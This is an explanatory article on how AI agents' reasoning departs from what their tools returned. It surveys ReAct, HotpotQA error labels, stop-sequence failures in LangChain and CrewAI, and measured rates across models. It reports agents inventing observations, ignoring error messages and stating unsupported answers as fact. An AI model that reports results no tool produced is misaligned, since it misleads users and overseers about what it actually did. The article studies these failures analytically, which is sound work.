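# When AI agents' reasoning ignores or contradicts what their tools returned

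## How tool results enter an agent's reasoning, and how the reasoning can depart from them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can call tools, such as a web search, a database query or a shell command, and read their results. Tools can provide information that the model can't get from training, such as tomorrow's forecast or the contents of a company's database. They help only if the model's later reasoning takes account of what they return, and it does not always do so. Agents sometimes report figures from queries that never ran, hold on to an expectation that a search has just contradicted, or say that a program works when its last output was an error message.

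Researchers mostly classify such failures as "hallucination", a term that also covers many other errors. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) repeats a common division between factuality hallucinations, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's input. Tool results are also input, so disregarding them is closer to a faithfulness hallucination, and an agent can do this even when everything it writes is true.

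### The loop

Many agents follow the pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) sets out. The user states a task. The model writes a thought, which is reasoning about what to do next, and then a tool call. The harness, which is the program around the model, extracts the call from the model's output, runs the tool and adds the result, called the observation, to the context. The context is the text on which the model bases whatever it writes next. The model then writes another thought, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. The full record, from task to answer, is called the trajectory.

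Yao and colleagues write an agent's context at step t as c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The agent chooses its next action by a policy π(a_t | c_t), a probability distribution over actions given the context. Without thoughts, the agent chooses from a set A of actions on the environment, such as searches. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, and a thought is an action from L. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It is only added to the context, giving c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t), where â_t is the thought. Thoughts and observations therefore both influence the next action through the context.

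Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how the model emits a structured request and the application, rather than the model, runs the operation. The application then sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's response and the tool's result. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the application also returns a failed call as a result, with an error flag, so the model receives an error message as an observation like any other.

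Native function calling is an interface that uses structured messages for tool calls and a separate message type for results. In simpler harnesses, the model writes its calls as plain text. These harnesses need a stop sequence, a string at which the software ends generation, to keep the model from writing the result itself.

### One sequence of tokens

Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that chat software joins all the messages in a conversation into a single prompt, which the model reads in full every time. The model therefore doesn't receive the separate messages, each with its own author, that the user sees. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, chat models continue a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), as all models of their type do.

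Mistral's *Tool Calling* shows one such sequence in full. A user asks for 2+2, and the model has a calculator. The sequence contains, in order, the calculator's description, the question, the model's call, the calculator's result (4) and the model's answer (2+2=4). Control tokens, which are special markers that users cannot type, show where each part begins.

The example doesn't show whether the calculator's result affected the answer. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text before it, and a 4 in the result makes "4" a likely continuation. Training does too, because the model has seen that sum countless times. If the calculator had returned 5, the observation would make "5" more likely and training would make "4" more likely, and no step in the computation ensures that the model follows the observation. Developers do train models on tool use, which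 makes agreement with the observation more likely, perhaps very likely, but does not guarantee it. Control tokens mark which text came from the tool, but the model learns how much weight to give that text, and an ordinary harness parses calls without comparing the next thought to the last result.

The model's own errors also enter its context. If a thought contains a wrong figure, that figure remains there for all later steps, alongside the text the tool returned.

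### Four departures

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to reserve a restaurant's terrace in Cairo for lunch tomorrow if the weather is dry, and the indoor room if it is not. The agent reasons that it needs the forecast and calls a weather tool. The tool returns two lines, one forecasting 14 °C and rain at 13:00 and the other 11 °C and dry weather at 20:00. The agent should then conclude that it will rain at lunchtime and reserve the indoor room. It could mistakenly reserve the terrace in at least four ways.

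Right after making the tool call, before the harness has run anything, the model may write that the forecast is 26 °C and sunshine. This is an invented observation, which is a tool result that the model wrote itself, or asserted in its answer, when no tool returned it.

An agent making a booking may also receive a weather forecast and not use it. It reasons about the number of guests, then about the booking form, and chooses the terrace because the form lists it first. The forecast was in the context and was relevant to the task but had no effect, which makes it an ignored observation.

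In a third version, the agent does cite the forecast in its thought, but takes the dry line for 20:00 as the weather at lunch. This is a misread observation, in which the agent uses the result but gets it wrong. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a real case involving an agent that analysed manufacturing data. Asked for quality problems at a bonding station, the agent queried the database with an identifier it had made up, and the query returned zero rows. The agent took this to mean that no failures were on record, and reported that quality at the station was excellent.

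Finally, the agent may quote the 13:00 line correctly in its thought, add that it hardly ever rains in Cairo, and go ahead with the terrace. It has favored its prior belief (what the model would expect from training alone) over the observation.

All four runs end with the same booking, so they can be distinguished only by their trajectories. Even then, the categories can be hard to separate. An agent that never mentions the rain may have ignored it because of its expectations about Cairo's weather, but an annotator can label only what the thoughts contain. Researchers also define the categories differently. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which covers legal agents, has a category called "Observation Misuse". Its examples include a case date of 2018 misread as 2008 and a model that reads only the first of five statutes its tool returned, which is closer to ignoring an observation. *Failure as a Process*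 (2026), on coding agents, puts information that the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted into one class. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, sort actions by whether they are unfaithful to the instructions, the history or the current observation.

### Support and truth

All four departures involve an unsupported claim. As a working test, a claim in a thought is supported if it follows from the task text and the observations so far. The model's earlier thoughts do not count as support, because otherwise an agent could support a claim by repeating it. A guess labeled as a guess needs no support.

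The test adapts one by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They ask whether a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where s is the statement and P the source. "Follows" allows for a little arithmetic and common knowledge. In their example, a paragraph that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out, though the paragraph doesn't give his age. Labellers have to judge how much background knowledge a reader may use, which causes some of the disagreement between them. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) applies much the same test to agents, and clarifies that an agent that reports its tool's error or empty result has made a supported claim.

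Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the source is right. Suppose the Cairo forecast was wrong and lunchtime turns out dry. The terrace was then the better choice, so all four faulty runs look like successes, while the agent that read its forecast properly has 20 people indoors on a fine day. That agent still did the better job, because the others were lucky and their method will fail the next time a forecast of rain is accurate.

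This kind of luck is common enough to distort results. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested web-browsing agents on 220 tasks in English and Korean. They checked whether the answer appeared to complete the task, whether the agent had seen the required evidence, and whether that evidence supported the answer's main claims. The best agent, from Google's Gemini family, appeared to succeed on 83.2% of tasks but passed all three checks on only 48.6%. On 12.7% of tasks it appeared to succeed without having seen the required evidence, and on 21.8% it had seen the evidence but made claims that went beyond it. In one example, an agent had to find what the medical site WebMD says about burnout. It reached a page of loosely related search results, then confidently described a WebMD position that appeared nowhere on its screen. The description may well be accurate, but it is still an unsupported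 answer, meaning one that states as fact something no observation in the trajectory supports. Nam and colleagues concede that their criterion is strict and may give too little credit to answers that combine evidence with reasonable common sense.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scored support and factuality separately and found that claims supported by the retrieved pages were more factual than unsupported ones. But tools can be wrong, and sometimes they return a well-formed result with false content and no sign of a fault. An agent should therefore not believe every result. If it writes that rain in Cairo is unusual and queries a second weather service, or tells the user that it doubts the forecast and why, its reasoning has not departed from the result. In the fourth version of the trace, the agent's doubt replaces the result instead of leading to a check.

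### What a percentage is a percentage of

Published rates for these failures run from below 1% to above 90%, and much of the spread comes from studies using different denominators. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs of ten steps each, 40 runs fail. A tool returns an error message in 25 of the 100 runs. The agent ignores the error in ten of those 25, at a total of 12 steps, and eight of those ten runs fail.

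| Denominator | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Failed runs | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| All steps | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Runs in which an error message appeared | 10 of 25 | 40% |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 10% is how often a user should expect the problem. It would fall to 2% if the tools became more reliable and only five runs had an error, even though the agent would be just as careless with those errors. The 40% is a better measure of the agent's tendency to mishandle errors. The 20% is the share of failures that this problem causes, and it can rise without any change in the agent's behaviour. If the developers fixed 20 of the unrelated failures, it would become 8 of 20, or 40%.

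How often an agent appears to invent tool results depends on which runs are counted. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran 13 models on simulated tools and counted the runs in which the agent reported a tool's result although no tool had run. A model judge found this in 28 of 200 runs for GPT-4.1-mini (14%) and 29 of 200 for GPT-4o-mini (14.5%). But this failure is possible only in runs without a tool call, and GPT-4.1-mini had 30 of those while GPT-4o-mini had 120. Among those runs, the rates are 93% for GPT-4.1-mini and 24% for GPT-4o-mini.

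In *StateMirror* (2026), a study of coding agents, 46.6% of failed runs contained at least one hallucinated tool call, against 32.3% of successful runs and 43.9% of all 4,398. These rates imply that about four fifths of the runs failed, which is why the overall rate is close to the rate for failures. *Failure as a Process* covers 1,184 runs, all of them failed, and traces 30.7% of the decisive errors to a false premise. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents act on a false premise and still succeed. Other studies look at individual tool calls or answers instead of whole runs. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, the model made up 43% of identifier values over 72 tool calls. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), human assessors flagged unsupported claims in 5.0% of one customer-support agent's answers and 0.6% of another's. The rates per claim would probably be lower,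 since an answer usually contains several claims.

*AgentHallu* (2026) excludes runs that ended without an answer, runs of one or two steps, and runs on which four model judges all agreed. The remaining runs are therefore a hard test of methods that locate errors, but the share of each error type among them does not measure how often that error occurs in ordinary use.

### Who decides, and what kappa measures

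Human annotators can label each run by reading its trajectory, but this is slow, so samples tend to be small. A second language model can judge thousands of runs, though it makes errors of its own. Where the tools are deterministic, code can replay the calls. Gurram re-ran every stored call to the simulated tools that keep no state and reproduced all 10,396 observations, apart from run dates in forecasts. A program can then compare the values in an answer with those the correct call returns. Replay requires the least judgement, but it does not work on a live website or anything else that changes between the run and the check.

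To show that labels are reliable, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e the share on which they would agree if each labelled independently at their usual rates, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In Gurram's comparison between the program and the majority of three human annotators, both accepted the answer in 19 of 85 runs and both rejected it in 48; the program alone accepted 5, and the annotators alone 13. The observed agreement is therefore p_o = 67 / 85 = 0.7882. The program accepted 24 answers in total and the annotators 32, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = (24 × 32 + 61 × 53) / 85² = 0.5538. Kappa is 0.2344 / 0.4462, or 0.53, which is much less impressive than the raw agreement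 of 79%.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the failure is rare. If two annotators each flag five runs out of 100 but never the same one, they agree on 90% of runs, yet their kappa is slightly below zero.

Labels can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Gurram's three annotators agreed almost perfectly (0.877 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers), but the reference answers they were given only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and did not contain the correct values. An adjudicator used the replayed observations to check the 18 cases where the annotators and the program disagreed. The program was right in 16, the annotators in none, and two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and described a plausible result. However, only one person adjudicated, and Gurram wrote the program's rules while looking at parts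 of the same data.

Model judges' agreement with human labels varies widely with their instructions and with the input they receive. Gurram compared 17 combinations of judge and prompt against the same annotators and measured kappas from 0.21 to 0.72. Nam and colleagues got much better agreement by having their judge first extract the evidence from the screenshots as text and then rule on the claims. It agreed with human labels in 89% to 97% of cases, depending on the length of the run, compared with 58% to 72% for judges that received the images directly. Its kappa over 126 trajectories was 0.864. Three annotators also reviewed 27 runs in which the judge had found that the Gemini agent succeeded without seeing the required evidence, and all three found evidence missing in 25 of them.

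## ReAct on HotpotQA: 200 trajectories labelled by hand

Yao and colleagues, who introduced the ReAct loop, read 200 trajectories and recorded what went wrong in them. They attributed none of ReAct's failures to hallucination, compared with 56% of the failures of a method without tools. Their labels are too coarse to show that agents with a search tool stick to what they find.

The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on at least two Wikipedia passages. One question asks which president a US Navy admiral served under as ambassador to the United Kingdom, and identifies the admiral only as a collaborator of the author David Chanoff. Yao and colleagues prompted Google's PaLM-540B with six example trajectories they had written themselves, without training it for the task. The model could search for a Wikipedia page by title, look up a string on the page, or finish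 with an answer. A search returned the page's first five sentences or, if there was no such page, a list of similar titles. Yao and colleagues deliberately made the search weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

The comparison method was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model also reasons before it answers but has no tools, so it had to take every fact from its training. The prompt contained the same six examples without the actions and observations. ReAct's answers exactly matched the dataset's on 27.4% of questions, compared with 29.4% for chain of thought.

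### The error table

For each method, Yao and colleagues drew 50 trajectories with correct answers and 50 with incorrect ones at random, and labelled them by hand.

| Answer | Label | Definition | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True positive | Correct reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Correct | False positive | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| Incorrect | Reasoning error | Wrong reasoning, including failure to escape from repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
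| Incorrect | Search result error | Search returned nothing, or nothing useful | 23% | n/a |
| Incorrect | Hallucination | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Incorrect | Label ambiguity | Right answer that did not match the dataset's wording | 29% | 28% |

Wrong answers make up half of this sample but about 70% of all runs. After weighting by each method's accuracy, the estimated hallucination rate is about 1.6% across all ReAct runs (0.274 × 6%) and 44% across all chain-of-thought runs (0.294 × 14% + 0.706 × 56%). These are rough estimates from small samples, but chance cannot explain a gap that wide. Chance could easily explain the gap among correct answers, where three ReAct trajectories and seven chain-of-thought trajectories contained hallucinations. If both methods had the same underlying rate, a difference at least that large would occur about a third of the time (Fisher's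 exact test, p = 0.32).

The 0% is also imprecise because the sample is small. If the true rate among ReAct's failures were p, the chance of finding no case in 50 would be (1 − p)^50, which stays above 5% until p reaches 5.8%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of one failure in 20. The counts behind ReAct's other failure rates are unclear. Each trajectory in a sample of 50 counts for two percentage points, so 47%, 23% and 29% cannot be exact shares of 50 failures.

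### How the labels overlap

The labels are a bigger problem than the sample size. "Wrong reasoning" and "hallucinated reasoning" are hard to tell apart, and two chain-of-thought examples in the appendix suggest that the choice between them depended on whether the final answer was correct. Asked whether Vanderbilt or Emory University is older, the model gave the founding years 1873 and 1836, treated the larger number as the earlier date and concluded that Vanderbilt came first. It still answered "Emory University", which is correct. Asked whether Danny Green or James Worthy is older, the model gave the birth years 1987 and 1961, made the same mistake and wrongly answered "Danny Green". Yao and colleagues list the first run as a false positive and the second as a reasoning error.

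The 6% and 14% can therefore include errors other than hallucination, such as a slip in comparing two numbers. The same flaw in a thought could also be labelled a hallucination when the answer was right and a reasoning error when the answer was wrong. This may explain why all of ReAct's labelled hallucinations occur in runs with correct answers. One would expect invented facts to cause some wrong answers, as they did for chain of thought.

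The definitions don't mention observations either. Chain of thought has no observations, so a hallucinated fact there can only be a false one. A ReAct thought can be true and still have no support in anything the agent retrieved, and no label in the table covers that case.

### A correct answer after an empty search

The appendix contains one ReAct trajectory in which the agent clearly passes over a search result. The agent has to answer which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. It searches for "San Marco" and gets a page about a district of Venice. In its next thought, it correctly describes San Marco as a district but doesn't note that this is the wrong San Marco, and it moves on to the other game. The search for "About Time" returns no page and no similar titles. The agent then writes that About Time is a 2013 film, concludes that San Marco came out first, and submits "San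 Marco", which matches the dataset's answer.

The agent still has no release date for either game. The first observation was irrelevant and the second was empty, so the agent relied on its prior belief about a film with the same title. Its conclusion compares a part of Venice with a film. The answer is correct but fails the test for support set out earlier.

Yao and colleagues reasonably count the run as a false positive. But if About Time had been the older game, the same trajectory would have given a wrong answer, and three failure labels would fit: "search result error" because the search returned nothing, "reasoning error" because the reasoning was illogical, and "hallucination" because the fact about the film didn't come from any observation. A labeller who had to pick one could easily choose either of the first two, and the hallucination rate would remain at 0%.

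The failed HotpotQA trajectories in the appendix don't show how often this happened. The example of a ReAct reasoning error is a planning mistake. The agent has to identify an actress from the musical *Hairspray*, and it works through the list of her fellow cast members instead of looking up the show, though it reads the result correctly. The example of label ambiguity is more troubling. The question asks for the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an economics experiment. The agent looks up the psychologist Amos Tversky and answers "Israeli", where the dataset has "Israel-American". But economists usually credit the game to Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors, so the agent probably had the wrong man, and the difference in wording hid a factual error. The printed version leaves out a step, so it is unclear whether the agent got Tversky's name from a search result or from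 the model's own belief.

The task may have encouraged guessing. All six examples in the HotpotQA prompt end with a definite answer, so none shows an agent giving up for lack of evidence. FEVER, a second dataset in the same study, asks whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. It also allows "not enough information" as an answer, and one of its prompt examples uses it. Given the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program, the agent ran two searches, noted that neither result connected Soyuz to that program, and answered that it did not have enough information. The dataset marks the claim as refuted, so this answer counts as wrong, but it was more faithful to the search results than the correct answer to the board games question.

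### Repetition as an ignored observation

Yao and colleagues describe a frequent error pattern specific to ReAct, in which the model keeps repeating its previous thoughts and actions. They count this as a reasoning error, but an agent that repeats a search has already seen the result, so it is also ignoring an observation.

A trajectory from ALFWorld, a text-based household game, shows this more clearly. It comes from a restricted version of ReAct in which thoughts may only state the current goal. The agent has to put a clean knife on a countertop. It puts the knife there without cleaning it, then tries to put it there again. The game returns a message that nothing happens. The agent repeats the same thought and command several times in a row and gets the same message each time. Yao and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token,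 contributes to such loops, and that other decoding methods might help. If so, the loops come partly from how the software generates text, but the agent still doesn't use the game's message.

The table therefore puts only loose limits on how often ReAct's failures involved a thought that disregarded or replaced an observation. The share is close to zero if every reasoning error and search result error came from poor planning or bad luck with the search, and about 70% if all of them included such a thought. The true figure is presumably well inside that range. It is unlikely to be zero, since Yao and colleagues describe an ALFWorld run in which ReAct failed because one of its thoughts contained a hallucination. When a person deleted the hallucinated sentence and added some hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task.

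The evidence better supports the conclusion that search greatly reduced one kind of error. PaLM often made up the facts it needed when it had no tools, but the labellers seldom recorded hallucination when it could search Wikipedia.

### A separate label for misunderstanding

A year later, *ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used finer categories. Its 1,530 questions cover material such as flight records, a synthetic personal diary and a graph of scientific authors, chosen so that models would be unlikely to know the answers from training. ChatGPT without tools correctly answered 5.6% of the easy questions and 2.0% of the hard ones, so a lucky answer like "San Marco" is much less likely. A ReAct agent using GPT-3.5 and 13 tools reached 36.8% and 8.2%.

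Zhuang and colleagues then went through the agent's errors by hand, 377 on easy questions and 436 on hard ones. The most common error was wrong arguments in tool calls, which made up 44.56% of errors on easy questions and 48.23% on hard ones. The other categories were the wrong data source, tools that did not exist, overlong contexts, poor retrieval, hallucination and misunderstanding. They define misunderstanding as failing to understand an observation and then being unable to work out the next step or the answer. Hallucination includes invented observations, which stop sequences are meant to prevent.

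These categories at least separate an invented result from a misread one, but they have no obvious place for an agent that understands a result and then disregards it. The shares also cover only the errors that Zhuang and colleagues counted, not all failures, since the success rates imply about 506 failed easy questions and 667 failed hard ones.

Some recent labelling schemes would separate cases that ReAct's table combines. *D²Plan* (2026) has a category for agents that get only irrelevant search results and, without trying another query, answer from those results or from incorrect internal knowledge. A failed version of the San Marco run would fit this category closely. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) identifies looping by fixed thresholds, such as issuing the same search query three times on a shopping site. *SearchAuditor* (2026) requires annotators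 to identify one root cause and one critical step for each failed run, and forbids them to justify either with the correct answer.

### Failed queries about a table

In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined ReAct with a newer model and a different tool. The agent, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, receives a table from a computer science paper and a claim about it, and decides whether the table supports the claim, refutes it or contains too little information. It can query the table in SQL, a database language. Unlike the HotpotQA agent, it has the evidence in its context from the start, so it can still use the table if a query fails.

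Du and colleagues took 20 claims that the agent had judged wrongly and labelled the errors by hand, using more than one label where necessary. Nine cases (45%) involved reasoning errors, seven (35%) involved problems with the data, such as vague claims or messy tables, and five (25%) involved problems with the code. Among the reasoning errors, the agent often checked one part of a complex claim and neglected data relevant to the rest. Failed queries could also lead to illogical reasoning that was inconsistent with the table, but the paper gives no separate count for this. With only 20 cases, the 45% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 68%.

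Only 42% of query executions succeeded. Du and colleagues tried three programs that automatically rewrite an agent's instructions and keep the versions that score best. One of them, COPRO, made an SQL query compulsory. The success rate fell to 12%, but accuracy barely changed, from 61.5% to 62.0%. The agent was probably getting most of its answers by reading the table in its prompt, whatever the queries returned. Another program, SIMBA, told the agent to skip the query when the table already contained the answer. Tool use dropped from 90% to 35.4%, executions failed at about the same rate as before, and accuracy rose to 66.2%. The agent had fewer error messages to deal with, but Du and colleagues did not test whether it dealt with them any better.

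Recovery from errors seems to have depended on model size. In a closer comparison on 50 claims, Qwen3-32B could go back to the table after a failed query and continue by reasoning in words. The smaller Qwen3-8B did worse. On five claims it succeeded with chain of thought but failed with ReAct, each time because of a tool execution error. Instead of returning to the claim, the agent answered either that the table refuted it or that there was not enough information. A query that fails to run supports neither answer, and the table needed to check the claim was still in the context.

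## A text-based agent loop without a stop sequence: results written before the tool runs

In a text-based agent loop, the model writes its tool calls as ordinary text, and the harness has to stop it before it writes the results too. Otherwise, an agent can produce a complete trajectory, with searches, results and a conclusion, without running any tools. The usual safeguard is a stop sequence, which prevents many invented observations. Some models still invent results by skipping the observation and going straight from the tool call to a final answer.

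### Why the model writes the result

Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in a course on building agents, shows this failure in Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The prompt describes a weather tool and sets out a format: a question, then one or more rounds of thought, action and observation, then a final answer. When the user asks about the weather in London, the model writes a thought and a correct call to the weather tool. It then writes an observation that London is partly cloudy at 12 °C, a thought that it now knows the final answer, and a final answer with the same weather. The tool could not have run, because the lesson doesn't define the weather function until later.

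After the end of the tool call, the most likely next token is the one that begins "Observation", because the prompt puts an observation after every action. After that label, the most likely text is a weather report, and 12 °C with some cloud is a reasonable guess for London. The model then writes the next part of the format, a thought that the agent now knows the answer, and repeats the weather from its context. The prompt's instruction to treat the observation as the source of truth doesn't help once the model has written the observation itself. The final answer is faithful to an observation that no tool returned.

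Training can make a model more likely to stop after a call, but small risks add up over a long run. If a model kept writing after 2% of its calls, independently each time, about 18% of runs with ten calls would contain at least one invented observation.

Hugging Face then repeats the request with "Observation:" as a stop sequence, so the output ends with the tool call. The program runs the weather function, which always reports sunny weather with low temperatures, whatever the city. It adds the label and this result to the model's text and has the model continue. This time the model answers that London is sunny with low temperatures. The real observation appears in the same place and under the same label as the invented one did, so a model that reads the history later can't use the format to distinguish tool results from invented ones.

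People can't always tell an invented result from a real one either. A user of LlamaIndex, a framework for building agents, posted a trace in which the tool could return only two results, the games Final Fantasy and Call of Duty, each with a web page. The agent requested a racing game, and the observation was Forza Horizon, with no web page. Forza Horizon is a racing game, so the invented result fit the request better than either real one. Someone who didn't know the function would have had little reason to doubt it.

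### How stop sequences fail

Some harnesses don't set a stop sequence. LangChain's *create_react_agent*, a widely used implementation of ReAct, stops at "Observation:" by default. Developers can supply their own list of stop sequences or turn the setting off, and LangChain suggests turning it off for models that don't support them. LangChain also warns that this implementation is old and not well suited to production. Several other LangChain agents ran without a stop sequence until a contributor, mackong (2024), in *langchain[patch]: add stop for various non-openai agents*, added one.

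Some models don't accept stop sequences. According to OpenAI's *Class CompletionCreateParams.Stop*, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini do not support them. On OpenAI's forum, a developer reports in *Stop sequence doesn't work with gpt-5.1-chat-latest* that GPT-5.1 rejected the setting, which the previous model had accepted, and another quotes the same error for GPT-5.4 in *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?* OpenAI's newer Responses interface rejects "stop" as an unknown parameter, according to an error message quoted in *Does Responses API support `stop` parameter or not?*. These errors alert the developer to the problem, but the quickest way to clear them is to delete the setting, which leaves the agent running without its safeguard.

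Alibaba's Qwen team advises against using formats that depend on stop sequences, such as ReAct, with reasoning models like Qwen3. These models may write the stop string while thinking, perhaps when planning what to do with the next observation. Generation could then end before the model makes its tool call.

A stop sequence can fail even when the developer has set one. Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer (2025), in *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, describe a LangChain agent for engineers who investigate defective chips at Infineon. The standard ReAct prompt worked with Mixtral, but Llama 3 models did not stop at "Observation", which broke the loop. Dobrovsky and colleagues think the probable cause was a difference in tokenization. Models split text into tokens differently, so software that looks for a particular series of tokens,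 instead of a string of characters, can miss a word that is in the output. The researchers introduced a version of the prompt with the label "Response" and had the harness choose the stop sequence according to the model.

Software that does compare characters needs an exact match. LangChain's base agent, whose code appears in Supermodel's *_stop()*, stops generation at the label only when it follows a line break, or a line break and a tab. Generation continues if the model bolds the label, translates it into the user's language, or writes "Observations:" instead.

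The parser, the part of the harness that reads the model's output, determines what happens to the extra text. LangChain's parser for ReAct, as Supermodel's copy of the code shows, treats everything after "Action Input:" as the tool's argument, so an invented observation would become part of the search query. An older parser for chat models, in LangChain's source code, extracts the action correctly but keeps the model's whole text in the history. The tool runs, and the harness adds the real observation after the invented one. In the London example, the history would then contain two weather reports, one cloudy and one sunny, and the agent could use either in its next thought.

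### Three invented searches in CrewAI

CrewAI is another framework for building agents. *Agent does not actually invoke tools, only simulates tool usage*, a bug report by redvelvets on version 0.141.0, includes a full trace. The agent, running a self-hosted Qwen2.5-72B, had a web search tool and was asked to research AI in healthcare. In a single output, the model wrote three searches, on applications, challenges and potential, and followed each with a summary of search results. Each summary made five general points without a source, date or figure. The model then wrote a report based on the three summaries. The search function never ran, and the monitoring software recorded no tool activity. According to redvelvets, the same thing happened with GPT-4.

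Two safeguards had to fail for this to happen. First, generation continued past the first "Observation:", so either CrewAI sent no suitable stop sequence or the server hosting the model ignored it. The bug report doesn't establish which. Second, CrewAI accepted the answer. *Fix Issue #3154* (qizwiz, 2025), a proposed fix, traces this failure to the parser, which ends the run as soon as it finds "Final Answer:" without checking whether the same text also contains an action. CrewAI therefore never reached the code that runs tools.

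The proposed nine-line fix raised an error if the text contained both a tool call and a final answer. An automated code reviewer found two problems with it. First, another part of CrewAI caught all errors from the parser and returned the raw text as the final answer, so the invented report would still have reached the user. The tests had passed only because they called the parser directly. Second, the check would have rejected a legitimate tool call if its argument contained the words "Final Answer:".

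According to theorydelta, a secondary source on agent frameworks, CrewAI's maintainers closed the bug report in April 2026 without planning a fix. theorydelta also reports the failure in version 1.14.4, but in that test CrewAI had passed the model an empty list of tools, so the cause may have been different. The cause is also unclear in the discussion *Azure's o3 and o3-mini fail to call CrewAI tool*. A user ran one prompt more than 30 times with Claude 4, which always called the tool, while o3 and o3-mini did not. One possible explanation is that o3 doesn't support stop sequences, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

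### Rates for 13 models

Bug reports can't show how common the failure is. Gurram measured it in a harness that had both of these weaknesses, since it set no stop sequence and its parser gave a final answer priority over an action. The agents had simulated tools, including a weather service, a calendar and medical records. Ten of the 13 models attempted 200 tasks each, and the other three attempted 50 each. The runs come from an experiment in which Gurram corrupted an argument of the first tool call, but in runs where no call reached the tools, no argument was corrupted.

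A rule-based classifier counted a run as containing an invented result if the agent had received no tool output but its answer stated a result or action that only a tool could have supplied. It did not count empty answers, refusals, pure placeholders or statements of what the agent would do next. GPT-4.1-mini also judged the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs without a tool call | Invented result, by rule | Invented result, by model judge |
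|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 126 | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 190 | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 81 | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 12 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 78 | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 120 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 30 | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 28 | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 6 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
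| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 60 | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

"Without a tool call" here means the harness ran no call, though the model may have written one. Gurram had full logs for the nine proprietary models, which account for 469 of these runs. Of those, 462 ended with a single output that contained both a tool call and a final answer. The parser found the answer and ended the run, so the tool never received the request. A developer who counted only executed calls might conclude that Gemini-2.0-Flash rarely tried to use tools, when it had almost always written a call and then kept writing.

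The rates differ mainly because some models gave the harness more chances to end a run early. Across the 13 models, the share of runs without a call had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the rate of invented results. Larger models did not consistently do better. Qwen2.5-7B had one run without a call, while Qwen2.5-14B had 78, and GPT-4.1-nano did much better than GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o had a rate of zero, but over only 50 runs, so its true rate could be as high as about 7%.

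To test the rule, Gurram compared it with the GPT-4.1-mini judge on all 734 runs without a tool call. The judge agreed with 96.4% of the rule's positive labels, but the rule found only 66.3% of the cases the judge found, or 73.0% if pure placeholders are excluded. The rule-based rates are therefore lower bounds if the judge is right. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed closely with the first (kappa 0.92), but both models come from OpenAI and could make the same mistakes. Gurram treats the judges' figures as provisional until people have labelled the runs.

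The program that checks answers by replaying the tools provides some independent support, because it defines an invented result differently but ranks the models in a similar order. It also detected invented results at similar rates in baseline runs with no corrupted arguments, including 51.0% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 12.7% for GPT-4.1-mini, so the corruption is unlikely to have caused them.

The baseline runs also show how easily an evaluation can miss this problem. A simple test that checked each answer for words from a reference text accepted 63.4% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers, because they named the right city or event. The replay program accepted 5.6%.

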